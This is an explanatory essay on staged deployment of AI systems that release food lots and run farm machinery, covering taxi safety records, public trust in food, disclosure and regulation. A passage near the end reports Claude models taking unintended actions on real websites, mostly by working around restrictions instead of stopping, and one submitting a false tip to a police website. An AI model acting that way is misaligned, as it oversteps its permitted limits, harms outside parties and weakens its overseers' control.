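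A good record at ten plants is weak evidence that the next update will be free of faults. A cap on how much food depends on one version of the AI limits the harm from a new fault, even while nobody has noticed it. If all 100 plants shared the week-long fault described earlier, they would release about 192 contaminated lots. If only ten plants ran the new version, they would release about 19, just within the limit of 20 per fault suggested earlier.

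Staff could notice it much sooner by comparing plants. Together, the ten plants should block about four contaminated lots every working day. If the AI were working properly, the chance of it blocking nothing for two days would be under 1 in 1,000, provided that contaminated lots turn up independently. The plants could therefore stop after two days without a block, having released about eight contaminated lots.

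### After an update or a move

When conditions change, an assessor should carry over only part of a system's operating record, because discarding it all after every change would make staged deployment almost endless and keeping it all would be reckless. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much the assessor can keep. In their example, an automated car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 driving situations in each period, and 90% confident that the new period is no more dangerous than the old one.

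After 200 situations in the new season without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the failure rate there is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from the old season, winter, raises this to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 situations replace roughly 120 new ones, by the paper's estimate. More winter driving beyond that would add little.

A food plant can't use that exchange rate, because it depends on the beliefs assumed in the example. The method also needs a good reason to think that the new conditions are no worse. A food plant might have such a reason when it moves the AI from an old slicing line to a newer one that is easier to clean, but not when it moves the AI from cooked meat to raw salad. Plant-disease models trained in the laboratory did far worse in the field. That is a reason to expect worse results when such a model is moved to another crop or region,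 so shadow running should start again there.

The paper leaves software updates to future work, and they may be harder to judge because developers intend every fix as an improvement. In late 2025, Waymo updated its automated taxis to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

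Before an update takes control, a plant can test it on the stored records of every lot whose true condition is known. This may expose new mistakes, but it is less likely to if the supplier trained the update on the same lots. The new version can then run alongside the old one without controlling anything, before taking over at a few plants.

### The record of automated taxis

Automated taxis are the best-documented precedent for this kind of release. In California, companies have to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before they can apply to run a commercial service. The 2026 rules require a safety case, as well as 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles, according to Sidley's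 *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Fifty thousand miles of driving is weak evidence of how often a system crashes. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver has about an 82% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. The mileage rule can expose a very bad system, but most of the argument that a system is safe has to come from the safety case.

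The evidence from commercial use is much stronger. *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps in those years, while human drivers often didn't report real crashes, so the researchers read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. About 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

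Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and the count of human injury crashes for unreported ones.

Both comparisons exclude freeways. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Their judgements about police reports were subjective, and Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. As its title implies,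 some critics also think human drivers are too easy a standard. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and they say that beating it doesn't make a system "safe".

The results also aren't evidence that other companies' cars are safe. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates. Crash counts alone would be misleading, since Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

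Waymo's good record on city streets did not show how its cars would behave on freeways. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company paused the rides in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. The article adds that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, after three taxis entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country.

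The California DMV blocked Waymo's robotaxis from freeways but left the city service running, as a staged system should allow. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. But the public had been riding on freeways again for months with a fix that didn't work well enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest incidents also happened despite an earlier restriction.

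Some faults appear only at scale. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent remote staff requests at the same time for help crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out. The staff couldn't keep up and cars stalled in traffic, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). A trial with a few cars would probably not have revealed this problem. Before expanding from ten food plants to 100, the supplier should test whether its support staff and laboratories can handle requests from all 100 at once.

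### Driverless machines and trial sites on farms

Automated farm machinery has also come into use in stages. John Deere first sold its targeted sprayer in 2021 for bare ground, where anything green is a weed, and then extended it to the harder job of finding weeds among maize, soybeans and cotton. The driverless tractor it announced in 2022 began with tillage, when there is no growing crop to damage.

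Deere said its sprayer cut herbicide use by an average of 59% on more than a million acres in the 2024 season. That figure doesn't show how reliable the sprayer is, because missing weeds also saves herbicide. To judge reliability, a farmer would need to know how many weeds it missed and how much of the crop it sprayed by mistake, for each crop and software version. The taxi data are better partly because US regulators require companies to report crashes on public roads, a rule that doesn't cover tractors in fields.

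TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems, summarises a proposal by Tzachor and colleagues to introduce farm AI in stages. Developers would first test it in "digital sandboxes", where they can find and fix failures before wider release. A sandbox could be a simulated farm or a fenced trial field. A simulation can run through thousands of seasons quickly, but it includes only the weather, pests and weeds that somebody has programmed into it. A trial field can expose the AI to conditions that nobody anticipated, though some crops may be lost.

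Seasons make farm trials slow. A taxi fleet crosses thousands of junctions in a day, but a maize sprayer in one region usually gets one growing season a year, so a four-stage rollout with one season per stage would take four years. Adding fields in the same season helps only partly, because they share the same weather and many of the same weeds. Trials in both hemispheres could roughly double the pace. Each farmer could use the AI on only one field and treat the others as usual, which would limit any loss and provide a comparison.

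Bishop and colleagues expect their method to work best for small numbers of vehicles doing well-understood jobs in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine. In terms of collision risk, a driverless tractor in a fenced field comes close to this. Recognising weeds is a much less controlled task, because the plants change with the weather, soil and stage of growth.

### The risks of learning from use

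If an AI system is introduced at ten food plants first, the people who eat food from those plants are exposed to any early failures. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that using mishap-free testing to justify further testing exposes road users to undue risk, even if developers begin with good reason to think the system is probably perfect. He says phased updates have the same problem. He would base each step on the safety case instead of the miles driven.

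Koopman is right to distrust the starting belief. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong safety assessments. Their 2022 paper mentions early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, despite expensive development and checking.

Food producers can avoid more of this risk than carmakers can. A car in shadow mode can't show how traffic would have responded to its choices, but each lot of ham is contaminated or clean whatever the AI decides. The plants can therefore collect a year of evidence while hold-and-test protects their customers. Some risk remains once the AI takes control. If it really missed 4%, the ten plants could release up to 20 contaminated lots in about six months, whereas hold-and-test would have released about ten.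 The limit of three misses in a week would probably stop them sooner. The customers who received those lots would not have been asked to take part, so the plants shouldn't begin with meals for care homes or always test updates on the same communities.

A short trial can miss harm that appears slowly. Listeriosis can take as long as ten weeks to appear after a contaminated meal, so a six-week step could end before a doctor diagnosed the first patient. The processing plants can make each step longer than ten weeks, but damage to soil may take years to show. Farmers would have to watch for early signs, such as nitrogen in drainage water, and keep some fields on the old method for comparison.

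Commercial pressure grows with each step. Engadget notes that losing freeway access could change Waymo's routes, journey times and costs compared with its competitors. Waymo paused its own service in May, but the November ban came from a regulator that earned nothing from the rides. The ten plants should write their stopping rules before they see results and let someone outside the company enforce them. They also need to keep the cold storage for hold-and-test, even when a run of good results makes it look like a waste of money.

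## How the public forms trust, and what disclosure changes

By the time a release system has spread to 100 plants, its operators may have years of records on how often it fails. Consumers will have seen none of those records, and many won't know the system exists. They have opinions about AI in food anyway, and so far those opinions depend little on how well any particular system works.

### What people say about AI in food

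Balagtas and Bryant (2025) used the August 2025 round of *Consumer Food Insights*, Purdue University's monthly survey, to ask more than 1,200 American adults about six uses of AI. The university had asked shoppers the same questions in June 2023.

| Use of AI | Support, June 2023 | Support, August 2025 | Opposition, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing food waste on farms | 58% | 72% | 12% |
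| Applying pesticides more precisely | 53% | 70% | 13% |
| Helping shops avoid running out of stock | 57% | 66% | 12% |
| Helping people choose healthy, affordable food | 50% | 60% | 18% |
| Deciding how to breed plants | 36% | 55% | 18% |
| Reducing reliance on immigrant labour at harvest | 35% | 44% | 25% |

Support rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, though Balagtas and Bryant call the increase slight. Opposition fell by 7 points at most, so the new support seems to have come mainly from people who had been neutral. The wording of the questions probably helped, since most describe an AI that already achieves something desirable, such as less waste, and none mentions a drawback or a mistake. Someone who dislikes waste can say yes without having a view on whether the AI works.

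Trust was more moderate than support. When asked how much they trust AI to make decisions about keeping food safe, for example by detecting contamination, 44% of respondents said "some" and 25% said "a lot". Fewer trusted it to check quality, such as freshness and taste, with 34% saying "some" and 20% saying "a lot". Companies seem to have the opposite preference, since they already use AI to grade fruit but, as far as Hal King knows, not to make final safety decisions. Respondents may have been picturing a temperature alarm, which requires much less trust than a system that releases ham without a test.

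When Balagtas and Bryant asked how important it is that food producers tell people about their use of AI, 64% said very or extremely important. That is easy to say, and it doesn't show what people would do with the information. Asked to imagine two products at the same price, 45% said they would be likely to choose one labelled "AI-assisted" over one made without AI, and 23% said they would be unlikely to. Among people aged 65 and over, only 26% were likely to choose it.

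People interpreted the same label in opposite ways. Among those who would avoid the product, 70% said they don't trust AI to make safe decisions about food, while 53% of those who would choose it thought AI could improve food safety. People who were neutral or unsure most often said they didn't know enough about AI in food production to have an opinion.

Views of AI in general are also mixed. In the Purdue survey, 43% thought AI was having a positive effect on American society and 24% a negative one. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Someone can hold that view and still want an AI-guided sprayer that uses less herbicide, so answers to general questions about AI are a poor guide to what people think of a particular use.

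### Whether confidence in food follows its safety

Public trust in food AI will probably depend partly on trust in the food system that uses it, and that trust has fallen in the United States. The International Food Information Council (IFIC), an industry-funded group, has surveyed Americans' confidence in the safety of the country's food supply since 2012, when 78% were very or somewhat confident (IFIC, 2025). The Packer's *Why Americans Are Losing Faith in Food Safety* (2026) reports that the figure fell from 70% in 2023 to 55% in 2025. It rose slightly in spring 2026, just before iceberg lettuce carrying cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, made thousands of people ill.

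In a 2026 Gallup poll taken after that outbreak began, 65% of Americans were confident that food in most grocery stores is safe, down from 73% a year earlier. Confidence that the federal government can keep the food supply safe fell from 53% to 47%. Both are record lows, according to dpa-AFX's *Americans' Confidence In Food Safety Drops To New Low*.

The results were very different in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, where the Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026) surveyed 5,898 people and found that 94% were confident that the food they buy is safe to eat.

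Comparing the British 94% with IFIC's 55% exaggerates the gap, because people tend to be more confident in the food they choose than in a whole supply chain. Only 77% of the British respondents were confident in their country's food supply chain. Gallup's question about grocery food is a closer match for the 94%. Evans's *U.S. Adults Rate Their Diet as Healthy, Worry About Food Safety* reports that 73% of Americans were confident in that food in July 2025, when the British survey was also under way.

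How researchers recruit respondents also affects the result. In *Food and You 2*, 79% of people who knew something about the Food Standards Agency trusted it to do its job. The agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026), which uses an online panel, put the same kind of trust at 60–62%. These results differ by 17–19 points within one country, so small differences between countries are weak evidence that trust differs.

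Public confidence in food can rise without evidence that food has become safer, as it did in England in 2024. *Cases of Salmonella and Campylobacter highest in a decade*, from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), reports that infections with each of these common causes of food poisoning rose by 17.1% between 2023 and 2024. Meanwhile, the share of people confident in their food rose from 88–90% to 94%, according to Ipsos, which runs the survey. It was still 94% in summer 2025, and *Salmonella* cases that year reached 10,406, the most in a decade, according to UKHSA's *Salmonella cases in England at a decade high*. English food may not have become more dangerous, because case counts depend on how many sick people get tested and some infections don't come from food, but these figures don't explain why people felt safer.

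The American record is less one-sided. CDC's *FoodNet 2023 Preliminary Data* found that *Salmonella* and *Listeria* infections were about as common in 2023 as in 2016–2018, while *Campylobacter* and dangerous strains of *E. coli* became more common. Confidence in grocery food fell from 81% to 72% between 2019 and 2024, which may or may not have been a response to those increases. The fall in 2026 coincided with a real food safety failure. CBS News' *Food safety becomes an election issue* (2026) reported almost 20,000 laboratory-confirmed cyclospora cases from May to August, compared with 1,180 in the same months of 2025.

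The clearest evidence that public confidence depends on more than safety is the split between parties, which averages hide. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 74% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were confident in federal oversight of food safety. Two years later, under a Republican president, the figures were 30% and 70%, according to Salon's *Food safety fears are bipartisan. Trust in oversight isn't* (2026). Some change in confidence is reasonable, because a new government can change how well an agency works. But Democrats and Republicans buy food from the same shops, so a change in the food's safety can't explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions.

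People do respond to specific dangers they hear about. *Lettuce Talk About Food Safety* (Kalaitzandonakes, Coppess and Ellison, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of about 1,000 American adults, in which 49% said worries about foodborne illness had changed what groceries they bought in the past month. Worry about fresh vegetables rose, while worry about eggs didn't, although contaminated eggs had also made 134 people ill. Changes in buying were most common in the Midwest, which includes several of the states with the most cases of illness linked to lettuce. So trust can follow safety when a failure is large and widely reported and the news names the food. An AI system that gradually got worse at one task would meet none of those conditions.

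### Why shoppers judge institutions

A shopper can't learn a food plant's failure rate from experience. Suppose someone buys one pack of meat a week from the example plant. With hold-and-test, which releases two contaminated lots in every 10,000, they would buy from a contaminated lot about once every 96 years. With the AI, they would do so about once every 192 years, if the supplier's 1% figure is right. Even then, the pack might not make them ill, and if it did, they might have forgotten the meal by the time symptoms appeared.

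People therefore judge whoever vouches for the food. *Neophobia, Trust, and Perceived Risk in Consumer Responses to Sustainability-Relevant Food Innovations* (Mitra and Żakowska-Biemans, 2026) reviewed 288 studies of new foods and production methods, 80 of which examined trust. According to the review, consumers rarely see food being produced and often rely on certificates and on people and organisations they trust. Trust generally went with a more favourable response, though the link depended on whom people were asked about. Most of the studies measured what people said they would do, and few observed what they bought.

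These judgements depend heavily on what people think motivates companies. In 2025, 59% of Americans who lacked confidence in the food supply said the industry puts profit before safety, according to Food Safety News' *Polls Taken as Cyclospora Cases Passed 20,000 Show U.S. Food Safety Confidence* (2026). IFIC's Kris Sollid told The Packer that people who do have confidence often believe the same thing. The two groups may therefore be similarly suspicious of companies but differ in whether they think somebody keeps the companies in check.

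Genetically modified (GM) food is the best precedent for how people react when they can't see the evidence. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée clearly labelled as made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well at first, but by 1999 opinion had turned and the shops withdrew it, although nobody had found anything wrong with it. British ministers had spent years assuring people that beef was safe before announcing, in March 1996, a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human brain disease, and many people were unwilling to accept further official reassurance about food.

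Twenty years of evidence on genetically modified (GM) foods did not settle public doubts about their safety. In 2016, the US National Academies found no sign that foods from GM crops were riskier to eat than other foods. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of Americans still said GM foods were worse for people's health.

People who dislike a technology may come to distrust whoever approves it. Rinaldi, Mat Jalaluddin and colleagues (2025), in *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides*, report that past studies of GM food fit this explanation better than the alternative, which is that distrust of regulators made people reject GM food and a more trusted regulator would have led to more acceptance. In one such study, *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003), Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl gave people information from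 different sources. Trust in the source made little difference to how people reacted, and their attitude to GM food seemed to determine how far they trusted the source.

Putting a respected agency's name on food AI may not win public acceptance, because people who already dislike the idea may lower their opinion of the agency instead. This risk is smaller for AI than for GM food, since a large share of the public has not yet made up its mind about AI.

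### How people lose trust and regain it

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a large nuclear power plant in their community, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had a far larger effect than good news. The only item that raised trust by much was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

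Slovic offered several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Bad events are visible and happen on a particular day, but people rarely notice when nothing goes wrong. People also find sources of bad news more credible, and those who distrust an institution tend to avoid the contact that might change their minds. The earlier example of 100 plants shows how this could affect trust in AI. In an ordinary year, the AI would stop 100 contaminated lots that hold-and-test would have let into shops, and customers would not know. If a faulty update released 192 contaminated lots in one week, the failure would be widely reported.

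It can be reasonable to react more strongly to one failure than to several successes. If a supplier says its system misses one contaminated lot in 1,000 and it misses one of the first ten, the claim is probably false, whereas ten successes would have shown very little. But it is a mistake to react the same way to every failure, regardless of how many cases the system has handled.

Later research found that Slovic's asymmetry depends on what people already think. Poortinga and Pidgeon tested it in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), asking 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in the regulation of GM food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but supporters and opponents of GM food interpreted the same events differently, largely in line with their existing views. The stronger effect of bad news was clearest among people with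 no strong opinion. Many people have no strong opinion on food AI today, so an early, well-publicised failure could do lasting damage to their trust.

Both studies used imagined news, but surveys of actual food scares suggest that trust is somewhat more resilient. ConsumerAffairs' *Food recalls are making consumers increasingly wary of what they buy* reports a survey of 1,000 American adults for GS1 US, a product-data standards body. In it, 66% said a recall had made them hesitate to buy the same product or brand again, but only 9% said they would never buy it again. British trust in the Food Standards Agency fell for several surveys and then recovered. Republican confidence in American food oversight rose 20 points in two years, which shows that trust can also grow quickly for reasons unrelated to food.

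### Well-placed trust

Much of the advice to industry treats low trust as the problem. Sollid recommends repeating reassuring messages across many channels, and Balagtas and Bryant describe closing the "trust gap" as essential for wider acceptance of food AI. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks raising trust is the wrong aim. In her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, she argues that people should want to trust the trustworthy and distrust everyone else. Misplaced trust can be harmful, as it was for the people who invested with the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

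O'Neill says that placing trust well means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. For that, people need evidence they can use, and publishing more material does not always supply it. In her view, transparency removes secrecy but may do little to prevent deception, because an institution can publish thousands of accurate pages that mislead or that nobody can follow.

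She also thinks institutions should make themselves vulnerable to the people who depend on them. She gives the example of a shop that lets customers return socks without asking why. The shop loses money if the socks are poor, so the offer is some evidence of their quality. Slovic's citizens' board works in the same way, since the managers could not keep the plant running if the board objected. A food company might make a similar promise to return to hold-and-test automatically if the AI's misses exceeded a published limit. A supermarket or a laboratory would count the misses.

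The case against O'Neill's position is that too little trust harms people while they wait for better evidence. In a CBS News and YouGov poll from July 2026, described by Food Safety News, 40% of American adults said they were buying or eating less produce because of the cyclospora outbreak. Much of what they gave up was safe and good for them. A company that tells customers a recall is over, and explains what it fixed, helps them place trust well. But repeating a message until people feel better would work equally well if the lettuce were still contaminated, so it builds what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted trust.

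### What happens when people learn that AI made their food

A company that discloses its use of AI may lose customers even if the AI is excellent. Ruan, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Cutting or Trust Building*, ran three online experiments in China. They told some participants that a company was using AI to make a new product, told the others that it was using traditional methods, and asked everyone how likely they were to buy the product on a scale from 1 to 7.

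| Product | Participants | Traditional | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White tea | 160 | 5.87 | 5.49 |
| Wine | 200 | 4.88 | 4.18 |
| Rice wine | 200 | 5.21 | 4.76 |

In the wine experiment, people who read about AI were more inclined to think that the company was cutting costs at its customers' expense and that its intentions were suspicious. Ruan and colleagues argue that the first belief leads to the second, which makes people less willing to buy. Their analysis finds this chain, but it accounts for only about 0.09 of the 0.70-point difference in willingness to buy, so most of the effect must have come about in some other way.

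In the rice wine experiment, the effect of using AI depended heavily on the company's reputation. When a news report ranked the company last for taste and quality, using AI lowered willingness to buy by 0.83 points. When the report ranked it first, the difference was 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. But the report about the last-ranked company also mentioned mass lay-offs, which would make almost anyone suspect that the company was using AI to save money.

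People buy such drinks partly for the craft, which makes them difficult products for AI. Participants in the traditional groups read about clay jars, wooden vats or master brewers, so the experiments can't separate a dislike of AI from a liking for traditional craft. The experiments also concern AI that *makes* food, and people might respond better to AI that checks it. The effect of reputation seems likely to carry over to other settings. Participants knew nothing about how well either company's AI worked, yet a good reputation for taste was enough to remove the penalty. A well-known brand could therefore introduce a poor system with little resistance, while an obscure company with a better one would struggle.

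Similar penalties occur outside food. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI for a task were trusted less than people who said nothing. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. A company that expects nobody to find out therefore has a reason to keep quiet, which is the main argument against leaving disclosure up to companies.

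GM labelling gives some reason to think the penalty shrinks once disclosure is routine. Vermont briefly required labels on GM food in 2016. Kolodinsky and Lusk, in *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes toward Genetically Engineered Food* (2018), compared opinion there with opinion in the rest of the United States and found that opposition to GM food fell by 19% after the labels appeared. They suggest that the labels gave people a sense of control. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small state, and a label that appears on every company's products at once doesn't make any of them look unusual. But the result counts against the common fear that labels always act as a warning.

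A label may make people more or less willing to buy without helping them judge the AI system. For example, the same "AI-assisted" label could appear on meat from a plant whose AI suggests where to swab and on meat from a plant whose AI has replaced the laboratory.

### What disclosure has to contain

Trust can follow evidence only if disclosures are updated when the evidence changes. At a minimum, a disclosure should cover the AI's task, the conditions it was tested under, error rates, incidents, changes to the system and who checked it. The table gives invented entries for the ten plants that tried the release system together.

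| Subject | A statement of little use | A statement that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "AI-assisted" | The AI decides which lots of sliced cooked meat leave without waiting for a laboratory result |
| Tested conditions | "Tested in real plants" | Ten named plants, for one year; no raw or salad products |
| Error rates | "99.7% accurate" | Missed 9 of 1,000 contaminated lots and held back 300 of 99,000 clean ones |
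| Incidents | "No serious incidents" | Two recalls since the AI took control, with dates and causes |
| Changes | "Always improving" | Version 4 since 3 March; the error rates are for version 3 |
| Who checked | "Independently verified" | A named laboratory, paid by the supplier, retested 5,000 lots |

The accuracy figure and the error rates describe the same results, but a reader needs the error rates to work out that the AI probably misses fewer than about 1.6% of contaminated lots. The entry on changes is easy to leave out and may matter most, because it shows that the plants no longer run the software that was tested. Readers who know who paid the laboratory can look harder at its method, though the payment doesn't prove bias.

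Hardly any shoppers will read such a table in front of a fridge, and nobody should expect them to. They need a simple sign from a body that would withdraw it if the system got worse. Britain's Food Hygiene Rating Scheme comes close. Council inspectors score restaurants and other food businesses from 0 to 5, and a business can lose its 5 if its kitchen gets dirty. People can use the score without understanding the inspection. In the Food Standards Agency's 2025 survey, about 55% of people had checked a rating in the past year, up from 41–44% in earlier surveys. Among those who had heard of the scheme, the most common minimum score for buying food was 4.

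A rating for food AI would have to differ from a restaurant hygiene rating in two ways. A kitchen can change slowly between inspections, but one update can change a model in every plant overnight, so the rating should expire when the software changes. The rating should also apply only to a specific task, or people might trust a system to inspect ham because it scored well at sorting apples.

The people who work with the system need much more detail, and sooner. A supervisor starting a shift should know which products the tests left out, which kinds of contamination the AI tends to miss and whether the software changed overnight. When something unusual comes down the production line, this information is probably more useful than the explanations of single decisions discussed earlier.

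Auditors need to be able to disagree with the company, which requires the AI's decision and the laboratory result for every lot, including lots the company left out of its totals. They also need a description of how the laboratory decided which lots were contaminated. With only a summary, an auditor can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether the laboratory test missed the same lots as the AI.

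Regulators need to compare information from different companies, because a single plant's disclosure can't show that 100 plants run the same version of an AI system, or that six of them had unusual results in the same week. How regulators can make companies supply this information is a legal question, but even a voluntary disclosure should name the supplier and the version so that someone can combine the records.

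### Secrecy and incident reports

Companies have understandable reasons to share less than this. A record of alarms can become evidence in court, as Shawn Stevens warned, and a detailed account of what a model misses could help someone get contaminated food past it. One company's disclosure can also hurt others. In the GS1 US survey, 67% of people had avoided a whole category of food after a recall, according to ConsumerAffairs, and 59% had thrown away recalled food even though the recall didn't cover their area. A lettuce grower with clean fields may lose sales when a competitor discloses contamination, and may then decide not to disclose its own problems.

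Pooling records through a third party removes some of the risks of sharing them. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation safety problems and shared them with the names removed. Western Growers, a trade association for fresh-produce farms, runs a data-sharing platform called GreenLink on which growers can compare food-safety results without identifying themselves. Pools like these are good at revealing a fault that many sites share, since each site may have seen it only once. They don't help a shopper or a supermarket decide which company to trust, because the companies aren't named. An industry needs both quick anonymous reports of near misses and named reports of failures that reached the public.

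Named reports are rare in AI, and one from October 2026 shows their value and their limits. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

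Other developers can learn from a report like this what to look for in their own systems, and outsiders get a specific commitment to hold the company to. Such a report is also an admission against the company's interest, which makes it more credible than a promise to take safety seriously. The equivalent for a food company would be to announce that its AI had released lots it should have held, explain how that happened, and say that the plants had gone back to hold-and-test.

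In one of the incidents, in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had a good case, because the people affected by a mistake are often the only ones who can limit its effects, and they can't do that until they know about it.

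In food, the same delay could be far more serious. If a faulty update made the AI pass every lot for two months, the example plant would release about 17 contaminated lots, and 100 plants would release nearly 1,700. Customers would have eaten most of the food before the company said anything. A plant therefore needs to promise how quickly it will look for errors as well as how quickly it will report them, because reporting within 24 hours of discovery would help little if discovery took eight weeks.

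Incident reports alone can't show how often an AI system fails, because they leave out how many decisions it made and cover only the failures that somebody noticed. A company that searches hard for failures and publishes them may look worse than a competitor that doesn't search. If customers and journalists punish the company with more reported incidents, companies have a reason to stop looking. Food plants could reduce this problem by publishing, alongside their incident reports, the number of lots the AI had judged and the number a laboratory had rechecked. Readers could then see whether a company that reported no incidents had checked for any.

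## What regulators require and what they can check

A food company that voluntarily publishes its AI's error rates can stop publishing them if they get worse. Regulators can demand evidence even when it makes the company look bad, but how much they demand depends more on how the law classifies an AI system than on how much harm it could do. The law mostly treats a driverless tractor as a vehicle or a machine, an AI that approves food for release as part of the plant's own safety procedures, and a chatbot that advises farmers as ordinary software.

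| System | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless tractor | Outside approval in many cases, otherwise the maker's own assessment | No federal approval before sale | Outside approval if it legally counts as a tractor, otherwise usually the maker's own assessment |
| AI that releases food lots | No general approval of the AI; the food company must show that its controls work | The same | The same |
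| Chatbot advising farmers | Neither, but users must know it is an AI | Neither | Neither |

### A driverless tractor

In the EU, a vehicle that legally counts as a tractor normally needs type approval, meaning a national authority checks the design before the maker can sell it. The tractor rules largely assume a driver, so a field robot without a cab may fall under machinery law instead.

A new Machinery Regulation replaces the EU's 2006 machinery directive in January 2027. For most machines, the maker assesses the design itself and keeps a technical file. The maker must bring in an outside testing body if a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot when somebody walks in front of it. A maker might argue that a model no longer evolves once its training has ended, which could exempt many of the systems this rule seems meant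 to cover. The regulation also requires that a supervisor be able to stop a driverless machine remotely, and that changes to its safety software be kept on record for five years.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI, including rules on training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which takes machinery out of the main high-risk rules and requires the European Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half, new field robots will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation but not the extra AI requirements.

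Makers can't avoid the high-risk label just by saying that a machine is meant to save money. According to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a May 2026 summary by the law firm William Fry, the Commission counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its stated purpose, and this includes agricultural spraying systems. The July amendments narrowed the definition of a safety function but kept the test of whether failure would endanger people.

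No US federal agency approves driverless tractors before sale. California has long required an operator at the controls of most moving farm machinery, with narrow exceptions, but this workplace rule does not test the AI. Great Britain still uses rules based on the EU's 2006 directive, which let makers assess most farm machines themselves. In Northern Ireland, however, the new EU Machinery Regulation is among the laws covered by post-Brexit trading arrangements, according to a memorandum from the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026). The same robot could therefore face different AI requirements in Belfast and Birmingham.

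### An AI that releases food

The AI Act applies the high-risk label only to AI in certain regulated products, which don't include food, and to a list of sensitive uses. One of those uses is critical infrastructure, which covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not food. The label therefore doesn't appear to cover the example plant's release system, even though the system's whole purpose is to stop people getting *Listeria*.

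The European Commission's draft examples list an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. An AI that decides whether ham can go to shops would not count as high-risk, although its mistakes could kill people more directly.

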